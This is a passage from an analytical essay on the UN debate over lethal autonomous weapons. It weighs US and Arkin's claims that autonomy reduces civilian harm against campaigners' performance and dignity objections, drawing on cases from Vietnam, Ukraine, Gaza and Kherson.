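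An exception covers weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". Bangladesh feared that this would let a system choose its own victims within a general category. The chair's explanation deals with that fear, because it requires the people planning or carrying out the attack to have determined the group themselves, for example by picking out a particular enemy formation. If they specify only a class, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which tanks to attack, the exception does not apply.

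Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan had a different concern about the exception. A commander may pick out three vehicles in a wood and launch a munition that takes forty minutes to arrive. By then the vehicles may have moved and others may have taken their place. Ireland argued that the operator's assessment gets less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels, and it supported a Brazilian proposal to deal with this. The chair's explanation did not cover how long a commander's choice remains valid. The bus that returns to civilian use raises the same problem, but here the problem affects whether a weapon falls under the description at all.

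The agreement is also provisional. The chair called the paragraph a "working characterization", and Türkiye accepted it as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. An opponent could say, probably correctly, that governments agreed only because nothing depended on the wording yet, and that they would fight much harder over a binding text. Ireland argued that looking for a watertight description before negotiations is futile, because the precise language may not exist. Still, a group that included Russia, India, China and the United States adopted a functional description by consensus, which makes it difficult to maintain that the weapons cannot be defined well enough to begin negotiating.

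Van Rooijen blamed the United States, Russia and their allies for attempts to water the report down, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The description of the weapons survived that week more intact than many of the other provisions, but it does not determine what a treaty would ban. The ICRC called the draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled", but complained in the same paper that the text had no ban on targeting people. It also wanted to restore the limit to objects that are military by nature, which the chair had dropped since December.

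A government can accept the description in full and still believe that none of its own weapons need new rules. Russia joined the consensus, and a week later repeated that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. For Russia, the lack of a definition does not seem to be the main obstacle to a treaty.

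## The objection that autonomy may reduce civilian harm

The United States also argues that restricting autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. In its working paper of November 2026, quoted by Edwards, it cited states' experience as evidence that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". It added that hampering such "responsible innovation" would go against the humanitarian purposes of the CCW. In 2024 it had warned that new bans could hold back "smart" weapons and leave armies relying on "dumb" ones.

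This objection is more serious for the campaign than the other two, because the campaign wants to protect civilians. A treaty could fill a real gap in the law and define its terms perfectly, and still increase civilian deaths if it kept safer weapons out of use.

### The American examples

The United States presented the detailed evidence for the claim in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the expert group. Its main examples involve three kinds of technology: precise guidance, software that advises people, and weapons that choose their own targets.

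The best-known example of precise guidance is the bombing of the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route in North Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years without destroying it, then brought it down with a handful of laser-guided bombs. Fewer bombs generally mean less harm to people nearby. But airmen had chosen the bridge and pointed the laser at it, so the bombs did not select their own target.

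The campaign's treaty would not restrict advisory software. One example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to search drone video for objects of interest. Other programs estimate the likely damage around a target in minutes, where planners once needed hours or days. A commander who learns that a clinic is behind an ammunition depot can choose a smaller bomb or a different angle of attack. Kate Conroy (2024), a panellist at a Red Cross conference, recommended investing in displays that show decision-makers the civilian surroundings in real time.

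Only a few of the examples concern weapons that choose targets. C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, which gives commanders more time to consider their response. The CBU-105 bomb releases submunitions that use sensors to search for tanks and other armoured vehicles. The Small Diameter Bomb II is harder to classify because it can search for targets and rank them, but a pilot can also assign it a target.

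C-RAM is a convincing example. No gunner could react fast enough, and the campaign would not ban it. The CBU-105 is a less convincing one. After the Saudi-led coalition dropped CBU-105s in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch reported wounded civilians and unexploded submunitions, though the weapon is surely better than older cluster bombs, which scatter explosives over a whole area. The American paper gives no casualty figures for any of its examples.

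In most cases the United States also compares autonomous weapons with the wrong alternative. If a treaty banned drones that hunt people by themselves, an army could still use guided drones whose operators pick the targets, so it would not have to go back to unguided bombs. Letting the weapon choose saves lives only if it does better than a person with equally precise equipment.

One of the American examples supports the campaign's case. The United States cited a Pentagon policy that autonomous weapons should complete an attack within the time their commander intended, or else stop or request human input. The campaign wants to make such time limits compulsory.

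### Arkin's case for restrained robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made a more direct case for weapons that choose targets. He starts from how people behave in war. In a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, which he has cited, about one in ten admitted hitting a civilian or damaging property unnecessarily. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

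1. A soldier who is unsure whether someone is a threat may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire, and a commander can sacrifice it. In IEEE Spectrum, Arkin calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy.
2. Robots will eventually carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that penetrates walls, so they will have fewer doubts to resolve.
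3. A robot feels no fear or anger, and will not take revenge for a dead comrade.
4. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. Engineers could build a robot that does not.
5. Engineers could also add software that checks each attack against the laws of war and blocks the unlawful ones.

Arkin concludes that future robots could treat civilians better than soldiers do. He doesn't claim that they would be perfect or that existing robots are good enough. He has supported a moratorium rather than a ban.

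Soldiers who expect a threat can see one that isn't there and kill civilians as a result. In August 2021, American forces followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, believing it was part of a bomb plot. They then destroyed it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

The point about self-protection is weaker than it looks, because the operator of a remote-controlled drone is in no danger either. The advantage comes from taking the soldier off the battlefield, not from letting the machine choose its targets. The army that owns the machine also decides how certain a target must be before the machine fires, and a stricter threshold will let some enemies escape. The Ukrainian drone maker who expected everything in the field near Bakhmut to be dead evidently did not make caution a priority.

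Autonomous weapons have the advantage of not feeling anger, but they also lack the pity that sometimes stops a soldier from firing. The rest of the argument depends on whether they can distinguish civilians from fighters, because software designed to block unlawful attacks cannot protect a farmer it misidentifies as a fighter.

### Evidence from recent wars

No published study appears to compare civilian harm from autonomous and human-directed weapons in similar conditions. The autonomous weapons already in service provide little evidence for such a comparison. The ICRC (2026) reports that armed forces have generally used them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. The United States points out that such systems have operated for decades "without legal controversy", but a weapon's good record at sea is weak evidence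 of how it would perform in a town. There have also been serious mistakes in air defence. In 2003 a Patriot battery, one of the systems on the American list, identified a returning British Tornado as a missile, and its crew shot the plane down, killing both airmen.

The clearest recent figures come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Jamming often cuts a drone's radio link during its approach, and the software lets the drone continue to the target its operator picked. These figures are estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and they measure hits on the intended target rather than civilian harm.

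The figures from Gaza concern a system that advised people on targets. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) says that an Israeli system called Lavender marked tens of thousands of people as potential targets. Operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike, and the reported error rate was 10 percent. The Israeli magazine +972, which published these claims in 2024, said the error rate came from a manual check of several hundred names. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. According to these reports, people approved the strikes under rules that allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking Hamas member, so much of the harm would have come from what commanders permitted rather than from software errors.

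Gaza is therefore weak evidence that autonomous weapons kill more civilians. Stop Killer Robots (2025) obscured this when it told the UN that forces were reportedly using weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy" in both Gaza and Ukraine. By August 2026 the campaign was more careful, naming Ukraine as a place where autonomous weapons had reached the battlefield and putting Gaza and the American operations in Iran under "military AI more broadly".

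The reports from Gaza support the concern that human approval can become a formality, a risk the United States acknowledged in 2024. But the American side's evidence has the same limits. We cannot infer from the bridge at Thanh Hoa or the success rate of Ukrainian drones how well a weapon would choose between people.

### Accuracy and the number of attacks

Even proof that autonomy makes attacks more accurate would not settle whether it reduces civilian harm, because autonomy may also lead to more attacks.

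| | Attacks | Share wrongly hitting civilians | Wrongful hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-directed | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Autonomous | 4,000 | 2% | 80 |

Each autonomous attack is less than half as likely to go wrong, but there are 30 more wrongful hits in total. To cause fewer wrongful hits than before, the army would have to make fewer than 2,500 attacks at an error rate of 2%, or lower the error rate below 1.25% if it made 4,000.

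Autonomy could plausibly lead to more attacks because an army would no longer need an operator for each drone. Robotics companies warned, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that the weapons would allow wars "at a scale greater than ever". This is a prediction, but Lavender gives it some support because the software reportedly produced targets faster than officers could examine them properly.

An opponent of the treaty could reply that if the additional 3,000 strikes replaced an artillery bombardment, civilians might well be safer despite the 80 errors. The example also counts every wrongful hit equally, although one may injure a cyclist and another may kill a family. Judging whether autonomy reduces harm overall requires knowing what the army would have done without it, which accuracy tests do not measure.

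### Doubts about performance

Van Rooijen responds only briefly to the promised benefits, calling them "inflated claims". This is reasonably fair to the 2018 paper, since most of its examples do not involve weapons that choose targets. But that does not mean such weapons would perform badly.

Ingvild Bode, a scholar of international relations, replied to the United States at greater length in The Next Web's *AI has already been weaponized* (2018). She considered it "highly speculative" that killer robots could ever follow IHL, and noted that drone images from Afghanistan and elsewhere had not clearly shown who was a civilian and who was a combatant. However, people were looking at those images, so the example also counts against human operators. Her better argument is that the legal definition of a civilian is not written in a form that engineers could program. A man with a rifle may be a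 fighter or a shepherd guarding his animals, depending on what he is doing and why.

Van Rooijen's *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG's report* (2025), a speech to the UN, describes similar doubts. She reported researchers' warnings that AI cannot make the contextual judgements the laws of war require and may behave in unforeseen ways. She was summarising 29 submissions to the Secretary-General, not presenting findings of her own.

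Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told Lennon that disabled people are at particular risk because of the way they move, and that a machine can mistake a wheelchair for a weapon. She also said that facial recognition may fail to identify people with different skin tones correctly. She cited no battlefield case, but an average error rate could easily hide this kind of failure. A weapon that makes mistakes in 2% of attacks overall might make them far more often when it encounters a wheelchair, especially if its designers trained it on few examples of wheelchairs.

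These are practical replies, and better performance could defeat them. If realistic tests in towns showed that a weapon misidentified people in every group, including wheelchair users, less often than soldiers did, a campaigner who relied on misidentification alone would have to withdraw the objection.

Better sensors would do less to address the concerns of Article 36 (2015). Like Ireland, it worried about weapons that operate for a long time or over a wide area, and it added that commanders also understand the risks less well where many people and objects resemble the targets. These concerns are a good reason to limit how long and over how wide an area a weapon operates, but not to ban a weapon that stays within those limits.

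### The dignity argument

The campaign's other reply applies however well the weapons perform. Van Rooijen says that no machine can recognise a human as a human being. Her conclusion is the title of her CIVICUS interview, *Enabling machines to make life and death decisions is morally unjustifiable*. In its May 2025 statement, Stop Killer Robots argued that a weapon senses a person as "a collection of data points" and cannot respect human rights and dignity or understand what it means to end a life. It calls reducing people to data "digital dehumanisation".

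If this is right, a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would still wrong the soldiers it killed, because nobody would have considered them as people when it selected them. The ICRC (2026) likewise lists increased harm to civilians and combatants separately from the ethical problem of delegating life-and-death decisions.

Campaigners don't always separate ethical objections from technical ones. The coalition told the UN that anti-personnel systems would "inevitably" affect marginalised communities disproportionately because of biased data, and called this an ethical problem as well as a technical one. The problem is both, but better data could reduce it, so it is not a reason to ban a weapon that works equally well on everyone.

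Human Rights Watch has collected statements from religious leaders, scientists and others who call fully autonomous weapons "unconscionable" and "unethical". These statements are good evidence that many people find the idea repugnant, but they don't settle how much weight that feeling should have against any civilian lives the weapons might save.

Critics answer that a civilian may care more about surviving than about who chose the target. Parents in a besieged town would presumably prefer the weapon less likely to kill their children. Banning a safer weapon for the sake of dignity means accepting that some people may die as a result. The campaign accepts this in principle, since it would ban anti-personnel systems even if they never made a mistake, but its May 2025 statement did not mention the possible deaths.

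People also kill in war without recognising anyone as a person. An artillery crew firing at a map reference may never see the people it hits. Conroy finds the idea of machines making life-or-death decisions "utterly horrifying", but immediately goes on to discuss war itself.

The drone attacks in Kherson, in southern Ukraine, are an even harder case for the campaign. Russian forces killed more than 150 civilians there with armed drones over several months, according to Lennon, and a UN-appointed investigation concluded that the attacks were crimes against humanity. The operators could see their victims on camera and killed them deliberately. Human control did not protect these people, and neither did the operators' own safety, which Arkin expects to make restraint easier.

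But the drone attacks in Kherson hardly support the case for autonomy. A commander who wants to kill civilians could program a machine to do it, and would no longer need a pilot for each drone. A human operator can at least refuse, even though the operators in Kherson did not.

The critics' appeal to survival also concerns only some of the people at risk, since armies would mostly aim anti-personnel weapons at enemy soldiers. A soldier trying to surrender has reason to want a person watching who might understand the gesture. If machines recognised surrender more reliably than frightened troops do, however, he would have a better chance of surviving with the machine, and the case for having a person watch would rest on principle alone.

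That principle could still justify a ban. Governments prohibit torture without first asking whether it might save lives, and they could take the same approach to machines that select people to kill. At present they would have to ban these machines without knowing how many more civilians might die as a result, because armies have mostly used autonomous weapons where no civilians were present.
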